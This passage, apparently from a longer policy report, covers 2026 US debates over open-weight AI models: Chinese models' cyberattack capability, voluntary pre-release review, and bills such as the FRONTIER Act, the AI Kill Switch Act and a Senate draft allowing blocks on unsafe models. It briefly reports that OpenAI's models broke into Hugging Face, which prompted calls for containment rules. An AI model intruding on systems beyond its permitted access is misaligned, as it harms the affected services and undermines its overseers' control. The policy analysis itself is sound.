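The committees also warned that the danger was growing, citing an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They said this disproved the assumption that Chinese models were safely six months behind. But British testers had measured a range in July that included a five-month lag, so the finding mattered more because anyone could now download a model with this ability than because it suggested a shrinking gap.

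They also gave a recent example of harm. In September and October, attackers broke into several large South Korean financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is stronger evidence of misuse than most earlier cases. But DeepSeek also offers its models as a hosted service, so the use of its model alone does not show that the attackers needed the weights.

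### Open weights in the federal testing proposals

While officials argued about Chinese models, the administration was preparing a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models before release. In late July, reports suggested that the government might ask for up to 30 days' access and had not decided whether to treat open models differently, according to Latent Space's *Much ado about Open Weights* (2026). Moonshot did not submit K3 for review. The framework did not settle how to handle Chinese models, and a person quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) described restrictions on their use as a separate fight still under negotiation.

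In the House, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would give the government emergency shutdown powers. Mowshowitz, who had not yet read the full bill, said its licensing rules would apply only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. Open developers below those thresholds would be exempt, but some supporters of open weights feared that officials could later lower them. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

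The AI Kill Switch Act, also introduced in July, would require large providers to be able to shut down a model or cut off its customers. It covers only models that a company hosts, not copies that people run themselves. This spares open developers a duty they could not perform, which had been a major concern about SB 1047, but it also excludes the models that are hardest to stop.

Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That month, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including tests that models must pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Less than two months earlier, it had signed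 a letter that asked for protections against demonstrated harms and warned against premature restrictions. In October, Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed her own framework with a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Congress could pass both this bill and a testing law. The government could then encourage companies to publish models and still stop the most dangerous releases.

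A power to block models would affect open developers differently even if the law treated everyone alike. Officials would have to stop an open model before its weights were released, so they would need reliable tests and enough time to run them. Mowshowitz argued that a law cannot both let anyone publish any open model, whatever the government learns about it, and prevent the catastrophes that such a model makes possible. Supporters of open weights can accept this and still disagree about who should set the limit and how much evidence it should require. But if they reject every limit, they have to rely on defences being ready before each new model appears.
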